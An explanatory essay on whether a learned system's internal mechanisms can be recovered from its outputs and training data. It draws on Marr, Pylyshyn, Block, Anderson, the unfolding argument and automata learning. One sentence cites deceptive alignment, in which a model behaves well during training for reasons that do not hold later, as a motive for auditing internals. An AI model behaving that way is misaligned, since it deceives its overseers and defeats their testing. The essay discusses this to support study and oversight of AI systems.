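# Whether a learned system's internal mechanisms can be recovered from its behaviour and training data

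## What is being inferred, and from what

Most current AI systems are made by machine learning, in which a developer picks a general design and runs a training procedure on a very large body of examples. The resulting system may translate, write software or prove theorems, but often the developer cannot explain how it does so. Researchers can observe the system's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives to inputs (including the probabilities of possible outputs, where these are visible), and they have some knowledge of its training data. From these they want to infer its mechanism, meaning the internal states and causal steps by which it turns an input into an output. Psychologists have faced a version of this problem with people since the nineteenth century.

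### Networks, training and next-token prediction

A neural network is a long calculation made of small repeated units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₖ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b), where the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The same arrangement of units computes something different if the weights change. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that deep networks have billions of these adjustable numbers and can approximate any continuous function. A diagram of the layers therefore reveals very little about what a particular network does.

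Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. Each training step runs an example through the network and scores the output with a number L, the loss, which is larger the worse the output is. The step then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower L, and moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers L by replacing it with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Training repeats this a great many times with other examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the network ends up following.

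For a language model, the examples are text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Using natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design whose attention layers update the numbers representing each token with information from earlier tokens. The numbers for "bat" might at first include features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

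Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, on human ratings of its answers, and on problems for which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Capability improvements increasingly come from this later stage, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A current system's training data therefore includes ratings and rewards as well as human writing, and any inference from the data to the mechanism has to account for all of it.

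The transformer's software specifies a fixed series of matrix multiplications, which a patient person could carry out on paper. What they compute depends on the weights, which training found. With different weights, the same multiplications could add numbers, translate Finnish or produce noise. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

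### Function, algorithm and weights

Someone who asks how a system works may want to know its function, its algorithm or its weights. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs. The algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that computes this mapping, including how it represents information along the way. Anyone who has the weights and the network's design can run the network, and so also has the function. In principle they have the algorithm too, though working it out may take years. But the function isn't enough to identify the algorithm, since many algorithms can compute the same function, and even the algorithm isn't enough to identify the weights, since many settings of them can carry it out.

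Even the function a system computes has to be inferred. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller discusses Owen Flanagan's example of a computer that returns (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n for input n. The product is zero for inputs 1 to 5, so the computer returns those numbers unchanged. Anyone who saw only those results would guess that it always returns its input, but for input 6 it returns 126.

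The standard vocabulary for these distinctions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), explains it with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for them in two piles doesn't change the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, for example in Arabic numerals, from the right, carrying when a column passes nine. The implementation level covers the physical parts that run the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register using very different parts, and Marr mentions a computer built of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that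 ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe. He held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, leaving a wide choice at each.

Marr's scheme fits neural networks fairly well, with two complications. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, match the computational level to the training objective, the algorithmic level to the representations and procedures that training produced, and the implementation level to units and weights. But training only pushes a network towards the objective, and the function the finished network computes, mistakes included, can differ from it. The second complication is where to place the weights. Ku and colleagues treat them as implementation, while Keller and Eisenmann reserve that level for the physical substrate, which for a language model is computer hardware. Marr's four-level scheme in *From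 Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* suits networks better here because it includes a level between algorithm and hardware, at which an algorithm is committed to particular working parts. Weights fit there, since the same weights can run on many kinds of chip.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn supplied a second pair of terms, for comparing two systems. They are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same process to do so. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* illustrates the difference with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which fitted people's sentences into templates and replied like a therapist. Weizenbaum found it very hard to convince some users that they were not talking to a human. In those conversations ELIZA came close to weak equivalence with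 a human therapist, but nobody thinks therapists produce their replies by fitting sentences into templates.

Buller defines two weakly equivalent procedures as strongly equivalent if every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the counterparts occur in the same order. Pylyshyn also required the same functional architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations from which the steps are built. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider this too strict for comparing a brain with a transformer, and require only a looser similarity of process. They add that, in Marr's terms, weak equivalence is agreement at the computational level and strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense is agreement at the algorithmic level.

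### Two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to n

A small case makes all this concrete. One program starts with a total of zero and adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to n. Another computes n(n+1)/2. They agree for every whole number n. To see why, write the sum out forwards, and underneath it backwards:

1 + 2 + … + n

n + (n−1) + … + 1

There are n columns and each adds up to n+1, so the two rows together make n(n+1), and one row makes half of that.

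| | Loop | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer for n = 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Values on the way | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 6, 30 |
| Work for n = 5 | 5 additions to the total | one addition, one multiplication, one halving |
| Work for n = 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 additions to the total | one addition, one multiplication, one halving |

An investigator with black-box access can enter any n and read the answer, but can see nothing else. The function is easy to guess, and no later answer will contradict the guess. But more queries won't reveal whether the program contains a loop, because the programs give the same answers by different methods. They are weakly equivalent but not strongly equivalent.

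Running times can help the investigator tell the loop from the formula. For large n, doubling n roughly doubles the loop's running time and leaves the formula's almost unchanged. A single timing can't distinguish them, since a loop on a fast machine may finish before the formula on a slow one, so the investigator has to measure how the time grows with the input. Pylyshyn proposed using this kind of evidence in psychology. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), he answers the complaint that psychologists have only behaviour to go on, and so can never get past weak equivalence, by observing that "not all behavior is of the same kind". A theory has to reproduce people's answers, and their response times are evidence of how they arrived at them.

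The classic application is Saul Sternberg's memory experiment of the 1960s. People saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to report whether it had been on the list. One algorithm checks the remembered digits in turn and stops at a match; another always checks the whole list. Both give the same answers. If people stop at a match, each extra digit on the list should add only half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no", because on average the match turns up halfway through. Sternberg found the same increase for both, which pointed to the less efficient algorithm, which always checks the whole list.

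Timing evidence does not always distinguish one algorithm from another, though. A loop that counts down from n to 1 takes exactly as long as one that counts up, yet it passes through different subtotals (5, 9, 12 and 14 for n = 5). Pylyshyn therefore treated matching growth in running time as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. Buller's more basic objection is that running time belongs to the physical system carrying out an algorithm, not to the algorithm itself. On a machine that multiplies by repeated addition, the formula's running time also grows with n, so an investigator would wrongly infer a loop. Inferring steps from times therefore requires some prior knowledge of how the system carries out its steps, and Buller concludes that research on human cognitive procedures must be done together with research on the brain.

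Errors can also separate the programs. Ordinary 32-bit integers commonly wrap round to negative values above 2,147,483,647. On a machine that does this, the formula goes wrong from n = 46,341, where it returns −1,073,716,337, because it computes n(n+1) before halving it. The loop never handles anything larger than the answer, so it stays correct up to n = 65,535. As Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Strictly speaking, the two programs were never weakly equivalent on that machine, but an investigator who had tried only small inputs would not have noticed. Buller makes the related point that human errors are themselves outputs, so they cannot distinguish between theories that already reproduce all of them.

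This scheme is hard to apply to language models. For a text of given length, a transformer performs the same multiplications to produce its next token whether the question is easy or hard, so timing one token provides almost no evidence. Some researchers instead measure how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers, as a counterpart to human response time. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, consider this promising but warn that the written steps can misrepresent what drove the answer. Pylyshyn had the same worry about people who think aloud in experiments, because they leave steps out and may rationalise afterwards.

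Inspecting the running total would settle the matter for the summing programs. This requires internal access, which is the ability to read and change what is inside a system.

### The evidence people have, and what they want it for

Outsiders often lack that access. Ku and colleagues note that many leading developers release neither weights nor training data, which leaves only behaviour as evidence. When something is known about the training data, it provides a second, different kind of evidence. A network might be trained on a thousand pairs of n and the correct sum. Those pairs fit the loop, the formula and a memorised table equally well, so on their own they reveal no more about the algorithm than the same thousand answers read off the finished network. They become informative when combined with some knowledge of which solutions the training procedure tends to find. If the data also included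 every partial total, the loop would be more likely, though far from certain.

People want to infer a system's internal mechanisms for different reasons. Auditors of AI systems want to know the mechanisms because good behaviour in tests may not last. Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers wish during training for reasons that will not hold afterwards. Cognitive scientists want to know them because a language model can help explain the human mind only if it resembles the mind in more than its answers, and Shah and colleagues argue that a fit to human behaviour is not enough to show this. People who assess claims about AI mental states want to know them because, on many views, such states depend on how a system processes information. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for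 assessing AI consciousness, places information processing on a separate level from behaviour.

The best-known attempt to infer a system's internal mechanisms is the human-data claim, which starts from the training data. According to this claim, training on human-generated data leads a system to reproduce human cognitive functions, which may mean anything from weak equivalence on some tasks to strong equivalence with the human mind.

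## Different mechanisms with identical behaviour

An investigator who wants to show that a system reaches its answers the way people do has to rule out every other way of reaching them. Some of the alternatives are trivial. Flanagan's computer might finish its calculation by adding 2n − n where everyone assumed it added n. Buller points out that it would then reach the same number through different intermediate states. But philosophers and psychologists have also constructed alternatives that work in a thoroughly different way from the original. Each construction depends on premises that a real system may or may not satisfy.

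### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large and clever team listing every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A very simple machine then stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence.

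Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He extends the argument from typed conversation to behaviour in general. If every signal reaching a person's senses were rounded off finely enough, the person would behave no differently. Only finitely many sequences of rounded signals would be possible in a finite period, so a team could in principle list a response to each.

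Block's argument needs three premises: that the number of possible inputs is finite, that someone could in principle list a sensible reply to each, and that looking up replies isn't intelligence. Critics have disputed the conclusion he draws from the third. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. Whoever is right, the table and Aunt Bertha give the same replies by different means, which is enough for someone trying to infer a mechanism.

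### The reply from limits on size and time

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a table, and Block himself gives the numbers. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

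Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might type. Its size depends only on the possibilities for the judge's 50 sentences, so it has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. This is still far too many to store, given that a neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Finding a reply is less of a problem. If the tree lists the judge's 10¹⁵ possible sentences in alphabetical order, the machine can find the right one in about 50 comparisons by repeatedly halving the list.

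Block answers that his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample can refute such a claim. He adds that the table might even be physically possible in a region where matter is infinitely divisible. This seems a fair answer to behaviourists. But an investigator studying a system on an actual chip only has to choose among mechanisms that could fit on the chip, and a table covering every possible conversation wouldn't fit.

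The amount a system can store is a fact about its internals, so an investigator who appeals to it is not relying on outputs alone. Block makes a similar point about a proposal he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which counts sensible replies as intelligence only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search. This condition concerns internal processing, so anyone who adopts it accepts what Block was arguing for.

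The objection that a lookup table would be too large also applies only to tables that cover every possible input. A table of answers to ten thousand known test questions fits easily on a phone, so a tester has to ask questions that nobody could have prepared for. Block notes that ordinary people get bored, misread things and change the subject. A machine that only had to match them might manage with a small number of stored conversation trees and some tricks like ELIZA's.

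Some rivals with very different internal mechanisms don't need much storage. Block describes a computer that holds the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body and calculates how they will move, including those in the fingers on the keyboard. To simulate a year instead of an hour, it solves the same equations for longer. A second computer simulates the person's neurons, and a third simulates their psychological mechanisms using an adequate theory from the distant future. Block thinks that all three are arguably unintelligent, though he admits that he has only sketched part of the case. Limits on size and time don't obviously exclude the second and third. All three avoid the lookup table's explosive growth in storage by copying the person's own organisation at some level, which the table doesn't do. A limit on size therefore shortens the list of rivals, and the compact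 ones that Block describes have more in common with the person than the table does.

### Pictures, descriptions and processes that compensate

Psychologists faced a more practical version of the problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about what people use when they form a mental image. Some held that the mind stores something like a picture, a spatial array of points, while others held that it stores propositions, which are abstract statements about a thing's parts and how they relate. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the matter, because a theory of representation predicts nothing without a theory of the processes that operate on the representation. A change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation, so that the predicted behaviour stays the same.

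His proof is short. A theory needs an encoding E, which turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a transformation T, which turns one representation into another, and a decoding D, which turns a representation into a response. The response to S is then D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival form of representation, and suppose that some rule f pairs each of the original representations with exactly one of the rival's, and that f⁻¹ reverses the pairing. Give the rival theory these processes:

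E\*(S) = f(E(S)), T\* = f·T·f⁻¹, D\* = D·f⁻¹

T\* converts a rival representation back into the original form, applies the original transformation and converts the result into the rival form. The rival's response to S is therefore D·f⁻¹·f·T·f⁻¹·f·E(S). Each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it, which leaves D(T(E(S))), the original response. To match response times as well, Anderson assumes that the rival can run its operations fast enough for each T\* to take exactly as long as T.

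He compares two models of an experiment by Cooper and Shepard (1973), in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, the mind holds a list of statements giving the letter's lines, their lengths, and their angles to an axis, and each step changes the stated angles slightly. If the letter is 120 degrees from upright and each step covers 10 degrees, both models need 12 steps, and both predict longer times for greater tilts. The propositional model doesn't have to convert anything into a grid and back, so a mimicking process can be much simpler than the formula that guarantees one exists.

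These two models match step by step as well as in their outputs, so Buller would count them as strongly equivalent. They differ only in the form of the representation and the basic operations that work on it. Anderson accepts the consequence, and sympathises with readers who feel the distinction between two such models is almost meaningless. Under Pylyshyn's stricter definition, the models are still not strongly equivalent, because their basic operations differ.

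Critics could question two of the proof's premises. One is the reversible pairing f. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, counted it among five fallacies in Anderson's argument, and held that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance. For example, a picture of a chessboard fixes the distance between the knight and the king, but the statement "the knight attacks the king" is true of many positions. The picture cannot be recovered from the statement, so a mind that stored only the statement would confuse boards that a mind with pictures could tell apart. Anderson's theorem excludes such cases because it requires the rival to keep every distinction that the original makes. Anderson believes that propositions can do this if there are enough of them. The theorem therefore does not undermine an experiment that compares a detailed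 picture with a sparse description, but it does apply once the defender of descriptions is free to add whatever detail is needed to fit the data.

The other premise is the freedom to choose the processes and their speeds. Pylyshyn, who favoured propositions but rejected Anderson's conclusion, wanted to remove this freedom. He argued that theorists had to establish the mind's basic operations independently before using them to explain any particular result. One of his tests was whether an operation changes with what a person knows or wants. If it does, it can't be basic, because some further process must be taking that knowledge or desire into account. A theorist who had fixed the basic operations in this way couldn't speed them up to rescue a model. Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), but his original paper had already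 granted much of Pylyshyn's point. He wrote there that behavioural data might identify a single theory if someone could justify constraints on the range of theories allowed, though he didn't think anyone had yet done so.

### One at a time or all at once

Anderson, citing 1974 work by James Townsend, mentions that behaviour may also leave open whether a mental search is serial, taking items one at a time, or parallel, working on all of them together. In Sternberg's memory experiment, response times rose steadily with the number of digits on the list, and Buller concludes from this that people do not inspect all the remembered digits at once. The result rules out one parallel model, but another predicts exactly the same times as a serial search.

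Suppose first that a person compares the test digit with the remembered digits one by one, and that each comparison takes a random time that averages 40 milliseconds. In the simplest case, the chance that a comparison finishes in the next very short interval of dt milliseconds is dt/40, however long it has already been running. Checking n digits then takes 40n milliseconds on average.

Suppose instead that all the comparisons start together and share a fixed pool of mental capacity. While k of them remain unfinished, each gets 1/k of the pool, so its chance of finishing in the next instant dt is dt/(40k). The chance that any one of the k finishes is k × dt/(40k) = dt/40, the same as before. When one finishes, its share is split equally among the rest, and the same calculation applies with k − 1. The waits between completions therefore have the same distribution in both models, and six digits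 take 240 milliseconds on average in either. Collecting more response times of this kind will never distinguish the two models.

The parallel model does fail when each comparison has its own capacity and never slows the others. The average time until the last comparison finishes is then 40 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) milliseconds, or 98 milliseconds for six digits. Each added digit increases this time by less than the one before, whereas Sternberg found a straight-line increase.

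Later experimental designs get further by slowing down the items separately. Say that a person has to check two items, that each normally takes 100 milliseconds, and that the experimenter can make either of them harder to see, so that it takes 200. With fixed times, to keep the arithmetic simple, the models predict these totals in milliseconds:

| | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
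| Serial | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Parallel, separate capacities | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Each slowed item adds 100 milliseconds to the serial search, but slowing the second item adds no time to the parallel search, because the person is still waiting for the first. These patterns have different shapes, so the experimenter can tell the two searches apart without knowing in advance how fast either one runs.

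The design assumes that slowing one item doesn't change the time spent on the other. This fails with a shared pool, because an item that needs more work keeps drawing on the pool and can delay the other item. The shared pool again gives totals of 200, 300 and 400, the same as the serial search. So the experiment separates serial from parallel search only if the experimenter has a reason to reject the shared pool. This is still better than Anderson's result might suggest, because an experimenter can often defend an assumption about how a faint digit affects the digit next to it, and can then settle the question from behaviour.

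### Unfolding a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, some units' outputs feed back into the network and affect its next step. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in one direction only and no unit is used twice. An engineer can turn a recurrent network into a feed-forward one for any fixed number of steps by making a copy of its units for each step and wiring each copy to the next.

Doerig and colleagues based their 2019 unfolding argument on this construction. They used it to challenge theories on which consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, meaning the way its parts act on one another. Such a theory may count a recurrent network as conscious and its feed-forward twin as not conscious. But the two networks respond identically to every input, so no experiment that relies on what a subject says or does could test that distinction.

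Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, discuss the argument using a system small enough to work out by hand. It has two internal variables, x and y, each 0 or 1, and receives one input u, also 0 or 1, at every step. At each step x takes the old value of y, and y takes the value of (old x) ⊕ u. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The system's output is x. In symbols:

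xₜ₊₁ = yₜ, yₜ₊₁ = xₜ ⊕ uₜ, output = xₜ

Both x and y start at 0. At step 1, x takes y's old value, 0, and y becomes 0 ⊕ u₀ = u₀. At step 2, x becomes u₀, and y becomes 0 ⊕ u₁ = u₁. At step 3, x becomes u₁, and y becomes u₀ ⊕ u₂. Repeating these updates gives the table below, whose last column shows the outputs when the first four inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Step | x (the output) | y | Output for inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 |
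| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | u₀ | u₁ | 1 |
| 3 | u₁ | u₀ ⊕ u₂ | 0 |
| 4 | u₀ ⊕ u₂ | u₁ ⊕ u₃ | 0 |
| 5 | u₁ ⊕ u₃ | u₀ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ | 1 |

The feed-forward twin replaces the two variables with separate components x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁ and so on up to x₅, each of which computes its value once and keeps it. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the component y₁ computes 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and passes it to x₂. Then y₂ computes 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 and passes it to x₃, y₃ computes 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and passes it to x₄, and y₄ computes 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and passes it to x₅. The outputs x₀ to x₅ are therefore 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, as before. The outputs also match for any other inputs, because the twin evaluates the same equations. The table shows that the first two outputs are always 0, the next two are copies of u₀ and u₁, and the last two need one XOR gate each, so an even smaller circuit of two gates and some wire can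 reproduce all six outputs without feedback.

The unfolded twin works only for a fixed number of steps. If it was built to give six outputs, a test that runs to a seventh output will expose it, although the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can exclude every rival machine. Limiting the size of the candidate machines doesn't help much here. To handle 100 steps, the recurrent system still needs only its two variables, while the unfolded circuit needs 202 components, two for each step from 0 to 100. A table listing the outputs for every sequence of 100 inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. An investigator can rule out the table because of its size, but the unfolded circuit is small enough to build.

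The two systems are easy to tell apart with internal access. Suppose an investigator holds y at 0 throughout. In the recurrent system this means clamping one component, and every output is 0 because x always copies y. The unfolded circuit has no single component to clamp. Setting only y₁ to 0 produces 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 for the same inputs as before, and the investigator has to clamp y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄ together to get all zeros. Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument establishes only that the two systems have the same input-output behaviour, not whether they match inside. They leave open whether having one lasting component matters for consciousness.

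### Outputs, odds and internal evidence

Each of these arguments takes a system and constructs a second one with the same outputs but different internal mechanisms. If the construction works, no amount of output data can make an investigator certain which of the two is present, but one may still be more likely than the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. When both predict exactly the same outputs, that ratio is 1, so someone who starts with odds of a thousand to one against a lookup table still has those odds after a million conversations.

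The starting odds must come from other evidence, such as the system's size, how its makers built it, or the mechanisms found in similar systems. Anderson suggests also considering parsimony and efficiency. Buller is wary of this because Sternberg's result suggests that the brain doesn't always use the most efficient method, even in a simple task.

Behaviour also rules out many models, because most models of a given ability predict different outputs. Anderson stresses that even a model with perfect mimics can be refuted. An experiment that refutes it also refutes all the mimics. In 1978, he thought that no explicit model of imagery, whether pictorial or propositional, came close to accounting for the existing results, so finding one that did was more useful than choosing between the two kinds.

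None of the constructions shows that internal evidence would be equally indecisive. An observer has to interpret internal states too, but Ma and Kanai (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that what a state does is independent of how anyone interprets it. In an example they discuss, one person reads a changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth and another reads it as stock-market prices. Under either reading, the voltage opens or closes the next gate in the circuit, and an intervention shows which. The Bayesian model in *From cacophony to hierarchy* likewise gives more weight to evidence of fine-grained organisation than to surface evidence, although its assessments are illustrative and rest on stipulated readings of the evidence.

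Anderson expected that the matter would be settled if researchers could open the brain and watch it operating on pictures or on propositions. He doubted that this could be done in practice, because no neuroscientist had found anything like direct evidence of either. Defenders of the picture theory later pointed to brain scans showing activity during imagery in visual areas that are laid out like a map of what the eye sees. Pylyshyn remained unconvinced, and the debate turned to what those areas do with the information.

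## Recovering a machine or a network from queries

Anderson thought behaviour might identify a single theory of the mind if someone could justify limits on the theories allowed. Such limits are easy to state for some machines and networks, and black-box access is then enough to recover all or most of what is inside.

### Machines with a limited number of states

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has an output, and the next state depends only on the current state and the input. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a machine with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. Someone presses the buttons for an hour and finds that 0 always turns the light off and 1 always turns it on. These observations fit the obvious machine with two states, on and off, but they could also fit a larger machine that behaves the same way until someone presses 1 four times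 in a row.

This is an instance of Moore's 1956 theorem that no finite experiment can rule out every other machine. The idea of the proof is that, for any number of presses N, a machine with enough states to count them can imitate the two-state machine for N presses and then turn its light off permanently.

These rivals need states to count, so a limit on the number of states excludes them. If the machine has at most K states and the experimenter can reset it, any two such machines that ever behave differently will do so on some sequence of at most 2K − 2 presses. We can prove this by pooling the states of both machines, at most 2K in all, and sorting them into groups by whether the light is on. We then split any group whose members behave differently after one press, then after two, and so on. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will. There are at least two groups at the start and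 never more than 2K, so at most 2K − 2 rounds can split anything. For K = 2, the experimenter only has to try the four sequences of two presses. For K = 20, there are 2³⁸ sequences to try, or about 275 billion.

### Angluin's algorithm

In 1987 Dana Angluin published a much faster method, called L\*. It assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the light is on after a given sequence of presses. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete diagram of the machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher has to supply a sequence for which the diagram is wrong.

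Van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva (2017), in *Optimizing automata learning via monads*, work through an example that amounts to a machine with one button and a light. The light is on at the start, off after exactly one press, and on after two or more, but the learner doesn't know this.

The learner first finds that the light is on before any press and off after one press, so these must be different states. After two presses the light is on again, which looks like the starting state, so the learner proposes a two-state machine whose light alternates. The teacher rejects this machine and points out that the light is on after three presses, when an alternating light would be off.

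The learner now records the light after zero to four presses: on, off, on, on, on. The light is on both at the start and after two presses, but one more press turns it off in the first case and leaves it on in the second, so these can't be the same state. The learner therefore adds a column to its table for the light after one further press.

| Presses so far | Light now | Light after one more press | State |
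| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | on | off | A |
| 1 | off | on | B |
| 2 | on | on | C |
| 3 | on | on | C |
| 4 | on | on | C |

The table has three different rows, so the learner proposes three states. A press leads from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to C. The teacher accepts this proposal, and the run ends after six membership queries and two equivalence queries.

L\* never adds a state that the smallest correct machine lacks, because two rows differ only when some further sequence of presses produces different outputs. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the diagram, so the process must end. Angluin proved that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the smallest correct machine and the length of the longest counterexample, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) recounts.

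This doesn't get round Moore's theorem, because someone with only black-box access has no teacher who can answer equivalence queries. Van Heerdt and colleagues note that engineers often use random testing instead, which loses some accuracy. If a two-button machine misbehaves only after one particular sequence of 40 presses, a random sequence of that length has about one chance in a trillion of triggering the fault. L\* is still very useful when a machine is unlikely to have many hidden states. Engineers have used automata learning to find bugs in network protocols, and according to the survey article *Model learning*, the most efficient algorithms in use still follow Angluin's framework.

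Even a perfect run returns the smallest machine with the right behaviour, which need not be the machine being queried. The MIT lecture shows a two-state and a five-state machine that nobody could tell apart from outside. The smallest machine is also unique only among deterministic machines, which are in one state at a time. If a machine can occupy several states at once, and its light is on whenever any of them is an "on" state, two states are enough for the example above. A press moves it from A to B, and from B to both A and B. Van Heerdt and colleagues point out that such machines can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones, and that several different ones may tie for smallest.

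### Linear systems

Engineers ran into the same problem with systems whose state is a list of continuous quantities, such as voltages or temperatures. In a linear system, the next state and the output are both weighted sums:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), y(k) = Cx(k) + Du(k)

Here u(k) is the input at step k, y(k) is the output, x(k) is the state, and A, B, C and D are matrices of fixed numbers. If the system starts at rest and receives a single pulse of size 1, its outputs are D, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. In the 1960s B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman showed how to construct a minimal realization directly from this sequence, that is, a system that produces the sequence with as few state variables as possible.

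De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, a survey of the field, gives the uniqueness result. For any two minimal realizations of the same system there is exactly one invertible matrix T that turns one into the other:

Ã = T⁻¹AT, B̃ = T⁻¹B, C̃ = CT, D̃ = D

The change of coordinates doesn't affect the outputs because each T cancels with a T⁻¹. For example, C̃ÃB̃ = CT·T⁻¹AT·T⁻¹B = CAB. Anderson used the same cancellation in a proof about mental images to show that rivals exist. For linear systems the converse also holds, so the only minimal rivals are those that describe the same state in different coordinates.

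A system with one state variable, x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) and y(k) = 3x(k), outputs 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on after a unit pulse. A system with x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 3u(k) and y(k) = x(k) produces the same outputs. The 0.5 is identifiable because each output is half the one before. The strengths of the input and output connections, 1 and 3 in the first system, are identifiable only as a product.

The restriction to minimal systems matters in practice because inputs and outputs determine only the part of a system that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal, as Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*. Suppose the system above also contains a quantity z, with z(k+1) = 2z(k) + u(k), which has no effect on x or y. After one pulse, the output fades towards zero while z doubles at every step. An engineer who mistook the minimal realization for the real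 system would wrongly conclude that the system is stable. De Schutter therefore warns that an input-output description can't always be used to study stability.

### What a single unit reveals

Neural networks have a similar ambiguity, even in a single unit. The function ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative totals with zero. The expressions 3 ReLU(2x − 4) and 6 ReLU(x − 2) use different weights but are the same function, which is zero up to a kink at x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. At x = 3, for example, the first gives 3 × 2 and the second gives 6 × 1, both 6.

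The unit c·ReLU(wx + b), with w positive, has a kink at x = −b/w, where its slope changes by cw. Multiplying w and b by any positive number λ and dividing c by λ changes neither. The unit has three adjustable numbers, but its outputs determine only the position of the kink and the change of slope. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because every intermediate value in one version is a fixed multiple of its counterpart in the other, so the two versions are strongly equivalent by Buller's definition.

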